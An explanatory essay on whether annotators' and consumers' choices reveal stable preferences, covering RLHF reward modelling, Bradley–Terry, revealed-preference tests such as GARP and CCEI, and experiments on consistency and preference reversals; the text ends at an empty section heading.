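# Inferring stable preferences from people who cannot explain their choices

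## What does it mean to infer a preference from a choice?

An annotator is a person paid or recruited to compare or rate the outputs of an AI system. Usually, the annotator reads two chatbot answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train their systems to produce the kind of answer that people pick, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF relies on the inference that an annotator who picks answer B prefers B and would pick it again. Economists draw much the same inference from what people buy. They use the term "revealed preference" for a preference that an observer attributes to someone based on their choices, without asking them.

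A choice doesn't always reveal a preference. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Poem A rhymes in couplets throughout. Poem B rhymes only occasionally but has odder details, such as the fish's three seconds of memory. Suppose an annotator picks B and gives no reason, or says that B rhymes better, which is false. The choice is equally usable for training in both cases, because the standard procedure doesn't use the reason. But the choice alone doesn't show a developer what led to it. The odd details may have won the annotator over without the annotator noticing, or B may have been fresher in the mind because it came second. The annotator may also have had no preference, and would have picked A on another day.

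### Choice, stated priority, rationale and decision weight

Much confusion in this area comes from using "preference" for four different things. A choice is picking B over A on one occasion. A stated priority is a general statement, made before choosing, of what matters to a person, such as "I like originality in a poem." A rationale is the reason a person gives for one choice, such as "It rhymes better." A decision weight is how strongly an attribute of the options influences a person's choices, estimated from those choices.

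Stated priorities and rationales are both reports, but they can differ without anyone being confused or dishonest. Someone who cares about originality in general may still pick one poem over another for its rhymes, because the two are equally original.

Nobody reports a decision weight, and nobody can read one off a single choice. The goldfish poems differ in rhyme, imagery and rhythm all at once, so one pick of B is compatible with a taste for any of these. Over many comparisons in which the features vary separately, the possibilities come apart. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated weights of this kind from people's scores for chatbot responses. They compared only responses that the same person had scored for the same prompt, so a generous scorer or an easy topic could not distort the result. In simplified form their model is

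score = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

where c is a constant for that person and prompt, each x measures a feature of the response (its length, say, or its use of lists), and each w is the weight on that feature. Further terms allow for which chatbot wrote the response and where it stood on the screen. A weight of 3 on length would mean that a response one standard deviation longer tends to earn three more points, if the other measured features are equal. That is an association. If longer responses also tend to be more accurate and nobody measured accuracy, the weight on length will absorb some of the credit.

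### From choices to a score

RLHF pools all annotators' choices and fits a single scoring rule to them, rather than estimating weights for each annotator. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and its outline is still standard.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors also ranked responses from the resulting models, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. In the last stage, the chatbot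 answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. This stage used the reward model's scores in place of any human labels.

The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator picks one response over the other. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

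P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If option A scores 1.2 and option B scores 0.4, the model predicts that annotators will pick A about 69 times in 100. This is because exp(1.2) is about 3.32, exp(0.4) is about 1.49, and 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) is about 0.69. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same prediction, because only the difference of 0.8 matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

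Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picked A and 1.17 if the annotator picked B, so surprising choices change the scores more. If A wins 69 of 100 comparisons with B, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is the logarithm of 69/31, which is again 0.8.

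So a reward score doesn't measure whether a response is good in itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that describes practice as of 2026, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Many interfaces let annotators mark a response as slightly or much better on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard the strength of the preference by reducing these marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

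### What the pipeline takes for granted

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether RLHF data contain real preferences. It lists the assumptions behind RLHF: each annotator has a preference about the responses, the task captures that preference, and pooling the annotators' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree.

Everyone who fills in a form offering A and B will choose one, even if they had no preference beforehand. Some have no opinion, and survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes. Others form a view only while answering, which is called a constructed preference.

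Whether the task captures an annotator's preference depends on how the annotator interprets the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as practical. The instructions can also change the answer. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a conscientious contractor could have given opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses. The contractors were also mostly judging answers to other people's requests, and the researchers acknowledge that the contractors may have misread what the user wanted.

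Pooling is the assumption that is hardest to see in the arithmetic. In the InstructGPT project, two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so disagreement was routine. If 100 annotators each judged the earlier pair once and A won 69 of the comparisons, at least three different groups could have produced that result. The annotators might all lean mildly towards A, each with a 69% chance of picking it. Or 69 of them might firmly prefer A while 31 firmly prefer B. Or 38 might firmly prefer A while the other 62 have no view and pick at random, which adds 31 picks to each side on average. All three groups can produce the same data and the same score gap of 0.8, but only in the second group does the single score override a real minority. Asking the same annotators again would help to tell these cases apart, but adding more annotators would not.

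The Bradley–Terry model assigns probabilities to choices, so it does not require annotators to be perfectly consistent and can represent one who picks A three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. They object to training on choices that vary because of something that should not affect the score, such as the order of the responses, and on answers that do not reflect any preference.

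The classical theorem that lets economists represent preferences by one number holds only if the preferences meet certain conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert thinks essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the failure as a matter of degree, which seems closer to the truth. If one response answers the question and the other is gibberish, nearly everyone has a preference and the task captures it. The assumptions fail mainly in close calls and on questions of value, where developers most need human judgement.

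### Three kinds of stability

The question "Would the annotator choose the same way again?" is ambiguous, because "again" can mean at a later date, with the options presented differently, or by a different method.

A preference is stable over time if the person gives the same judgement when asked the same question again later. Researchers measure this as test–retest agreement, the share of judgements that stay the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. A changed answer need not be a mistake, since the person may have changed their mind.

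A judgement is stable across frames if it stays the same when the presentation changes but the options do not, for example when the left and right options swap places or the question is reworded without altering its meaning.

A preference is stable across ways of asking if different methods, such as picking one of two responses and scoring each by itself, identify the same favourite. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same responses. The two methods gave the same result in only about 41% of 500 comparisons. Most of the mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of comparisons one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in just 14% the methods produced opposite winners. Separate groups of annotators did the scoring and the picking, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. The result shows that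 the method affects what a developer records, but the study didn't measure how often one person would contradict themselves.

None of these properties guarantees another, so a developer who has checked one kind of stability has learned little about the others. One imaginary annotator favours whichever response comes first, whether picking between two responses or scoring them. This annotator will look perfectly reliable next month if the order is the same, but will reverse every judgement if someone swaps the responses. A second wants short answers on busy days and full ones on quiet days. On any given day, neither the layout nor the method affects this annotator's judgements, but a retest on a different sort of day fails. A third consistently picks the more accurate response when comparing two, but consistently gives the more detailed one a higher score when judging them singly. This annotator's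 judgements don't change with time or layout, but there is no single answer to which response this person prefers.

Whether people can explain a preference is separate from whether it is stable. A reader may pick the stranger of two poems every time, whatever the order or method of asking, and never manage to say what the attraction is. An annotator may pick the long answer on Monday "because it is thorough" and, faced with the same pair on Friday, pick the short one "because it gets to the point". Each rationale fits its choice, but the preference isn't stable. So whether someone gives a good reason, a mistaken one or none at all is no evidence of whether they will make the same choice again.

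If people's choices are stable, a developer can largely predict their next choice between similar responses without knowing their reasons. But a reward model also has to score responses unlike any that the annotators saw, and for those the reasons matter. Suppose two people both pick poem B, one for its imagery and the other for its loose rhythm. Their records are identical, but they would disagree about a poem with striking imagery and strict rhythm. The comparison alone does not show which feature the score should depend on.

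### The PRISM dataset

To see how choices, priorities and reasons relate, researchers need all three from the same people. Most preference datasets contain only choices. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) also collected priorities and reasons. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants from 75 countries through an online work platform, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants filled in a survey and then held conversations with chatbots, normally two on anything they liked, two on something that touched their values and two on a controversial topic. Participants wrote their own prompts, and up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt. The participant scored every answer and continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations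 and 68,371 scored responses.

| | How PRISM covers it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priority | Sliders for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses" | Once, before any conversation |
| Choice | A slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" for each response; the highest score counts as the choice | During each conversation |
| Rationale | Sliders for statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written" | After each conversation |
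| Decision weight | Not collected; Chen and colleagues estimated it from the scores | Afterwards |

The survey and the reasons use the same seven attributes: factuality, fluency, helpfulness, safety, creativity, range of viewpoints and fit with the participant's values. This makes the answers easy to compare, but participants weighed up reasons from a ready-made list rather than coming up with their own. They also wrote free comments on each conversation, about 29 words on average. These comments concern the whole conversation, so they are only loosely rationales for the opening choice. Because participants wrote their own prompts, the study had no planned retest, and the repeats it contains are accidental.

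In a follow-up study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and showed them the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that they had written in 2023; 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. The same people then ranked and scored four new conversations in one sitting, and their favourite was the same by both methods in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their general statements therefore held up better over two years than their particular judgements did within one sitting, but the comparison is loose because agreeing with one's own old words is easier than reproducing a judgement.

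Kirk and colleagues call the PRISM scores "contextual preferences". They avoid the term "revealed preference" because in economics it comes with assumptions that justify inferring a preference from a choice.

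## When do choices alone reveal a preference?

Those assumptions go back to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based only on what they buy. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, someone who buys basket A when they can afford basket B will not buy B on another occasion when they can afford A. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite list of purchases meeting a condition of this kind fits a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred baskets. Hal Varian turned the result into practical tests in 1982, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that economists still use them.

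### A contradiction between two purchases

Suppose that in week 1 apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and a person buys 4 apples and 1 pear. In week 2 apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the person buys 1 apple and 4 pears. The person spent 9 each week, but the other week's basket would have cost only 6, leaving 3 to spare. If more fruit is better than less, no single ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

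In general, a person reveals a preference for A over B by buying A when B cost no more. If B cost less, the preference is strict, because the person could have had B and something extra. Preferences also link up: someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C has indirectly revealed one for A over C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is then a single condition:

If a person's purchases reveal a preference for A over B, directly or through a chain, then A cost at least as much as B when the person bought B.

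With two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough. With three or more goods, some contradictions appear only across a chain of three or more purchases, which is why the condition covers chains.

By Afriat's theorem, purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is some utility function, with more always better, for which every purchase was the best the person could afford. It is easy to see why purchases that maximise such a function must satisfy GARP. Each revealed preference means that the chosen basket had at least as much utility as the rejected one, and strictly more if the rejected one was cheaper. Following a contradictory loop back to its start would therefore give a basket more utility than itself, which is impossible.

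The other direction needs a construction, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out. Give each purchase k a utility level u(k) and a positive number λ(k), which works as the value of extra money at that moment. For every pair of purchases j and k, the numbers must satisfy

u(j) ≤ u(k) + λ(k) × (cost of basket j at k's prices − amount spent at k)

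In the contradictory example, this would require the pear basket's level to be at least 3λ(1) below the apple basket's, and the apple basket's to be at least 3λ(2) below the pear basket's. No numbers can satisfy both conditions. Afriat showed that suitable numbers always exist when GARP holds. The utility of any basket is then the smallest value of the right-hand side across all the purchases, with that basket in place of j.

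Now suppose the person had bought more of whichever fruit was cheap: 1 apple and 7 pears in week 1, then 7 apples and 1 pear in week 2. Each basket costs 9, and the other would have cost 15, so there is no conflict. Setting both levels to 0 and both λs to 1 gives, for a apples and b pears,

U = the smaller of (2a + b − 9) and (a + 2b − 9)

The budget in week 1 is 9, so the first term cannot exceed 0, and a basket of 1 apple and 7 pears gives exactly 0. The same holds for the other basket in week 2, so both purchases maximise this function.

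But other functions also work. Raising the second purchase's level from 0 to 5 still satisfies the inequalities. Under the original numbers the person is indifferent between the two baskets, but under the new ones they clearly prefer the one with 7 apples. Even consistent choices can therefore leave open which of two things a person would rather have, which is why Krishnamurthy recommends estimating a set of utility functions rather than a single best one.

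### How badly do choices conflict?

A pass-or-fail test treats one slip in 50 purchases the same as constant self-contradiction, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. The most common measure, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), counts a rejected basket as affordable only if it cost no more than some fraction e of what the person spent. The CCEI is the largest e between 0 and 1 at which the contradictions disappear.

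In the fruit example, each rejected basket cost 6 when the person spent 9. When e is above 2/3, the cut-off is above 6 and the purchases still contradict each other. At 2/3 the cut-off is exactly 6, so neither preference counts as strict and GARP allows the two baskets to tie, which makes the CCEI 2/3. A person who satisfies GARP scores 1. A score of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each purchase above everything that was more than 5% cheaper.

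Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, describe two alternative measures. The money-pump index is the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the conflict between their choices. Here the trader buys the pear basket for 6 in week 1 and the apple basket for 6 in week 2, and sells the person each basket for 9 in the week they want it. The trader's profit is 6 of the 18 the person spends, or one third. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with one another, which here is one out of two.

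The CCEI can equal 1 despite a GARP violation if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. Suppose someone pays 9 for 4 apples and 1 pear when 1 apple and 7 pears would also have cost 9. Later, when each fruit costs 1, they pay 8 for the second basket although the first would have cost 5. These choices violate GARP, but reducing e even slightly below 1 removes the first comparison and therefore the violation. Money-pump measures do not have this flaw, but they can jump when a person's purchases change slightly.

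### How consistent are people?

Many experiments test GARP with gambles instead of fruit. The participant divides tokens between two accounts, knowing that a coin toss will decide which one pays out. The accounts convert tokens to cash at different rates, which act as prices and change from round to round. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi and colleagues (2014) ran this task with members of Dutch households and drew each participant's budgets at random. The average CCEI was 0.881.

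Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the choices that 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China made in an experiment and in the supermarket. Each customer made 22 of these token decisions, and the researchers also had 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchases. In the experiment, 28.2% of participants satisfied GARP fully, and the average CCEI was 0.941. In the supermarket, 15.5% did, and the average was 0.946. Simulated shoppers who divided their budgets at random did much worse. Only 1.5% of them had a CCEI above 0.9 on the experiment's budgets, and 6.2% on the supermarket's.

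The supermarket scores look less impressive under a tougher comparison. The researchers shuffled each person's budget shares between rounds or months. In the experiment, 77% of people had actual choices that were more consistent than almost all the shuffled versions, but in the supermarket only 23% did. A shopper who spends about the same share on meat every month will score well however the shares are shuffled. High supermarket scores may therefore reflect steady habits more than any response to prices.

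Consistency in one setting also did not predict consistency in the other, since the correlation between the two scores was close to zero. Among 302 other customers who did three different tasks in one experiment, consistency scores correlated at 0.25 to 0.41 between tasks. Within the supermarket, scores from different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. If consistency were a general skill of knowing one's own preferences, these correlations should be higher.

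The more decisions people make, the more chances they have to violate GARP. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP across all 50, and the average CCEI was 0.870. Even so, training a general forecasting model on artificial purchase histories that satisfy GARP helped it predict the participants' choices. Its error was 31% lower for the next choice, and 17–18% lower over the next 5 to 15 choices, than that of the same model without this training. Part of the gain may come simply from learning how budgets and prices work, but people who fail the strict test are evidently not choosing at random.

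### Choosers without language

In the 1970s John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and colleagues gave rats a limited number of lever presses to divide between two drinks, root beer and Collins mix. They varied how much liquid each press delivered. When they reduced the amount of one drink per press, they also gave the rat enough extra presses to obtain its old combination. If the rat then took more of that drink than before, it would be choosing a combination it could have had earlier and had passed over. The rats mostly shifted towards the other drink, as the weak axiom requires.

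In *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017) tested two rhesus monkeys over several months. A touchscreen showed two bundles of two drinks each, with bars showing the amounts, and the monkey received the bundle it touched. The researchers varied the amounts to find the trades that left a monkey choosing each bundle equally often. One monkey would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice. They then checked whether the preferences formed a single order. In the most demanding set of 106 tests, the monkeys chose against the implied order in an average of 0.4% to 8.5% of trials, and indices modelled on the CCEI ranged from 0.83 to 1.

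The monkeys did not choose the same way every time. The researchers therefore counted a bundle as preferred if a monkey chose it more often than the alternative, and tested whether these majority choices were consistent. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* applied the same design to people, who chose between milkshakes that varied in fat and sugar and did not need to explain their choices.

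Choices can reveal a preference even in an animal with only 302 neurons. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) held worms at the border between two streams of edible bacteria and counted how often they swallowed in each. Diluting a food raised its price, in the sense that a worm had to swallow more often for the same meal. The worms' choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), but the researchers averaged over about 15 worms at each price ratio, so the result describes a typical worm rather than an individual.

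These experiments show that a chooser can have consistent preferences, and that an observer can find out what they are, even if the chooser can't give a reason. But consistent choices reveal little about how the chooser made them. Katzen and colleagues stress that people can pass the consistency test without reasoning, so passing doesn't show that they reasoned. For example, a shopper who always spends half the money on apples and half on pears passes perfectly, because this rule produces exactly the purchases that maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. The shopper may never have thought about which combination they like best.

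### When passing means little

A single purchase always satisfies the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because there is no other purchase for it to conflict with. Two purchases can conflict only if each basket was affordable when the person bought the other. If prices never change and income only rises, a person who spends all their money can't violate GARP.

Even a well-designed pair of budgets is a weak test. In the fruit example, the person fails only by spending, in both weeks, more than two thirds of the money on whichever fruit is more expensive that week. Someone who divided the money at random would still pass eight times in nine.

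Adding goods makes the test weaker still. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give a similar two-budget example in which 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and do not become extreme. Choices violate GARP only if spending is lopsided toward goods that are relatively expensive at the time. With hundreds of goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread it thinly, so very few possible choices are that lopsided.

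In *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, Seror (2026) studied the purchases of 480 American households across 379 food categories. Purchases sampled from two different households were compatible with a single utility function with an average probability of 0.99, so a pairwise test would have treated nearly all the households as having the same preferences. But when Seror sorted households into groups whose members all had to be jointly compatible, two households landed in the same group only 37% of the time.

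Passing GARP also doesn't show that a preference will last, because the test assumes preferences are stable. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave their monkeys 100–175 ml of grape juice before a session, and the monkeys then gave up much less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. Their trade-off curves also changed shape, as expected of animals that have had enough grape juice. A utility function estimated while the monkeys were thirsty would have been accurate only for that period. Conversely, someone whose taste changes between two purchases may fail GARP even though each purchase was what they wanted at the time.

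High consistency scores don't guarantee that the chooser wants anything worth promoting. Andrews warns that a perfectly consistent system can be pursuing a terrible objective. Andrews also cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on four kinds of budget task, higher than people in comparable experiments, though the tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets.

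### From budgets to comparisons

An annotator comparing two chatbot responses faces no prices, so picking A over B reveals something about those two responses and nothing about any other. A purchase is much more informative because it bears on every basket the person could have afforded. Without prices, GARP only rules out loops, so an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A.

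This reduced test has its own version of Afriat's theorem. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a score can rank every pair of responses the way annotators tend to if and only if their preferences are transitive, meaning free of loops. The "only if" part holds because a loop would require A to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible.

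To run the test, a developer needs at least three responses to the same prompt and one annotator's judgement on every pair. Three comparisons have eight possible sets of answers, and two of them form a loop, so an annotator who flips a coin passes 75% of the time. That falls to 37.5% with four responses and all six pairs, and to 12% with five responses and all ten pairs. A handful of responses per prompt is therefore enough for a reasonable test, if the annotator compares every pair separately.

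Preference datasets rarely look like this. If each prompt comes with one pair of responses and one annotator judges it once, the choices cannot form a loop, so the dataset passes the consistency test however the annotators chose. A ranking cannot contain a loop either, so the comparisons taken from the InstructGPT contractors' rankings are consistent by construction, as are comparisons taken from slider scores such as PRISM's.

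The reason for these designs is economic. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, and a developer who assumes transitivity can skip most of them. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) makes this point and proposes looking for loops instead of asking annotators the same question twice, but it does not test the proposal experimentally. A developer can't get both benefits from the same comparisons, because the skipped pairs are the ones that would reveal a loop.

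Looking for loops is also an unreliable way to catch an annotator who always picks the response on the left. If the pairs are shown as A and B, then B and C, then C and A, this annotator picks A, B and C, which is a loop. If the last pair is shown as A and C instead, the annotator picks A, B and A, and passes the check. Someone who always picks the longer response passes under any layout, because ranking responses by length can't produce a loop. For an annotator whose tastes change from day to day, the result depends on whether they make all the comparisons on the same day.

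Tests for loops do find them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, includes a test of AI models acting as judges. The test covers only groups of three answers in which two of the choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, because otherwise the third choice can't create a loop. GPT-4o completed the loop in 4.7% of these groups, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. Choosing at random would complete it in half of them. Human annotators may do better or worse than the models. Psychologists have long studied how people's choices come to form loops, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives one common explanation, that a different attribute dominates each comparison.

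In human preference data, inconsistent judgements seem to occur mostly in matters of taste and controversy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large collection of comparisons in which roughly three quarters of the pairs are objective and uncontroversial, while loops and conflicting labels cluster in the rest. Its developers correct or give less weight to judgements that create loops and contradict a trusted reward model. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but nobody can use the cleaned data to measure how consistent the annotators were.

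The test also has to be applied to one person's choices at a time. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a similar example to argue for training methods that do not need a single score. When each annotator judges only one of the pairs, which is common, a loop in the pooled data is no evidence that anyone contradicted themselves.

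### Why Bradley–Terry assumes more

Even if the choices contain no loops, the Bradley–Terry model may not fit them. Rawat describes the model as strictly stronger than GARP, because it requires a particular numerical pattern in the choice probabilities as well as a consistent order.

Suppose an annotator picks A over B 69% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. In the model, each of these percentages corresponds to a score gap of 0.8. The gaps must add up, so A scores 1.6 above C, and the model predicts that the annotator will pick A over C 83% of the time. If the annotator instead picks A over C only 60% of the time, they still favor A over B, B over C and A over C, so their order is consistent, but no three scores reproduce those percentages. An economist would also call someone who always picks A over B consistent, but the model gives a probability of exactly 1 only if the gap is infinite.

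The comparison with GARP needs qualifying because the Bradley–Terry model describes how often people choose each option, while the loop test checks individual choices. An annotator who follows the model exactly, with the gaps above, would still produce a loop about 16% of the time when judging each of the three pairs once. One loop is therefore weak evidence against the model, just as one odd choice by a monkey was weak evidence against a stable ranking of juices. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues could separate noise from real inconsistency because their monkeys faced the same choices repeatedly, but a developer with only one judgement per pair cannot.

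## How much do people's choices depend on how they are asked?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for people whose choices form a loop even when they make each comparison many times. He designed five gambles, a to e. Gamble a had a 7 in 24 chance of paying $5.00. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a slightly better chance, so e had an 11 in 24 chance of paying $4.00. Tversky expected some people to pick the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because they would ignore the small difference in chance, but to pick e over a, because they would notice the large one.

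In a preliminary session, eight of 18 Harvard students leaned this way. Over five weeks, each of the eight judged every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers hard to remember. One student picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight had loops in their majority choices, and Tversky found the contradiction statistically significant in five. Another student described his rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted, but doubted that it would produce a loop.

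### Loops or changing rankings?

A loop in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that they ever had looped preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She ranks three places A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. She is consistent every day, but over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A most of the time. The pooled choices of three annotators with these rankings would form the same loop.

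Their test therefore lets a person's ranking change between judgements, and requires only that each ranking is free of loops. For any three options x, y and z, this implies

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Any single ranking satisfies this limit. If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z, and the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In every other case the total is at most 1, so the average over many rankings is also at most 1.

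Tversky's student exceeded the limit, with a total of 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15 for gambles a, d and e. But with only 20 choices per pair, someone who obeys the limit could easily get such results by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student broke the limit significantly in two of the sets, and two violations in 54 tests is no more than chance would produce. The test is reasonably sensitive, since it detected about 77% of real violations in simulations. Birnbaum (2010) also found few people whose choices fit the kind of rule Tversky had proposed.

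Persistent loops therefore seem to be rare. But this defence of transitivity assumes that a person's ranking can change from one judgement to the next, and a reward model requires a stable ranking.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Larger and more reliable contradictions appear when people answer the same question in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose one bet from each of several pairs of imaginary bets. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every pair contained a safe bet, with a good chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a poorer chance of a large win, and the two paid about the same on average. Of the students, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe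 bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of students never made it.

Random slips can't explain these reversals. The students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%. Under the best-fitting version of a random-error model, the two kinds of reversal would have been equally common. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

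Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with a student who reversed in this way. He had judged these two bets three times:

- Safe bet: 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points, 1 in 36 to lose 100.
- Long shot: 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points, 25 in 36 to lose 150.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, 386 and 385 points. When choosing between them, the student compared the chances of losing, which were tiny for the safe bet and about two thirds for the long shot, and he picked the safe bet every time. When pricing the long shot, he reasoned that he had about a one-third chance of winning, so he set the price at 550, about a third of the prize. This ignored the likely loss of 150 points, which lowers the bet's average payout by 104. He priced the safe bet at its full prize of 400. He therefore put a higher price on the long shot, although he preferred to play the safe bet.

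A toy calculation shows how a change in decision weights can reverse the order. The chance of winning is 0.97 for the safe bet and 0.31 for the long shot. As fractions of 1,600 points, the prizes are 0.25 and 1. Suppose that a bet's value is

w × chance of winning + (1 − w) × size of prize

where w is the weight on the chance of winning.

| | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing (w = 0.7) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
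| Pricing (w = 0.3) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The safe bet comes out ahead whenever w is above about 0.53. These weights are invented, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found evidence of such a shift in an experiment with 49 pairs of bets. More people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in the possible losses strongly predicted choices (0.82) but did not affect prices.

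The interviewer then showed the student how his answers could cost him money. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and then buy the safe bet from him for 401. He would end up with neither bet and 149 points poorer. He saw the problem, but still said he would be happier playing the safe bet. He could have removed the contradiction by pricing the long shot below 400, but he felt this would misstate what it was worth to him.

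Preference reversals persisted with real money and better controls, although economists had suspected they would vanish. David Grether and Charles Plott tested this in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), with experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Among choices of the safe bet, 56% led to a reversal when the money was imaginary and 70% when it was real. Real money didn't necessarily make people less consistent, because it also made them choose the safe bet less often, and reversals made up about a quarter of all decisions in both conditions. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

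The best evidence that reversals aren't noise comes from Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017). In that study, 184 people chose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. They also valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider to the sum they considered just as good. Separately, they chose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money, which let the researchers work out a second value for the bet.

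When the researchers used the values inferred from choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the usual direction. When they used the slider values, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Of those 117, 102 had picked the safe bet all eight times. The average value of the long shot was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 on the slider. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet every time.

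### Frames, decoys and anchors

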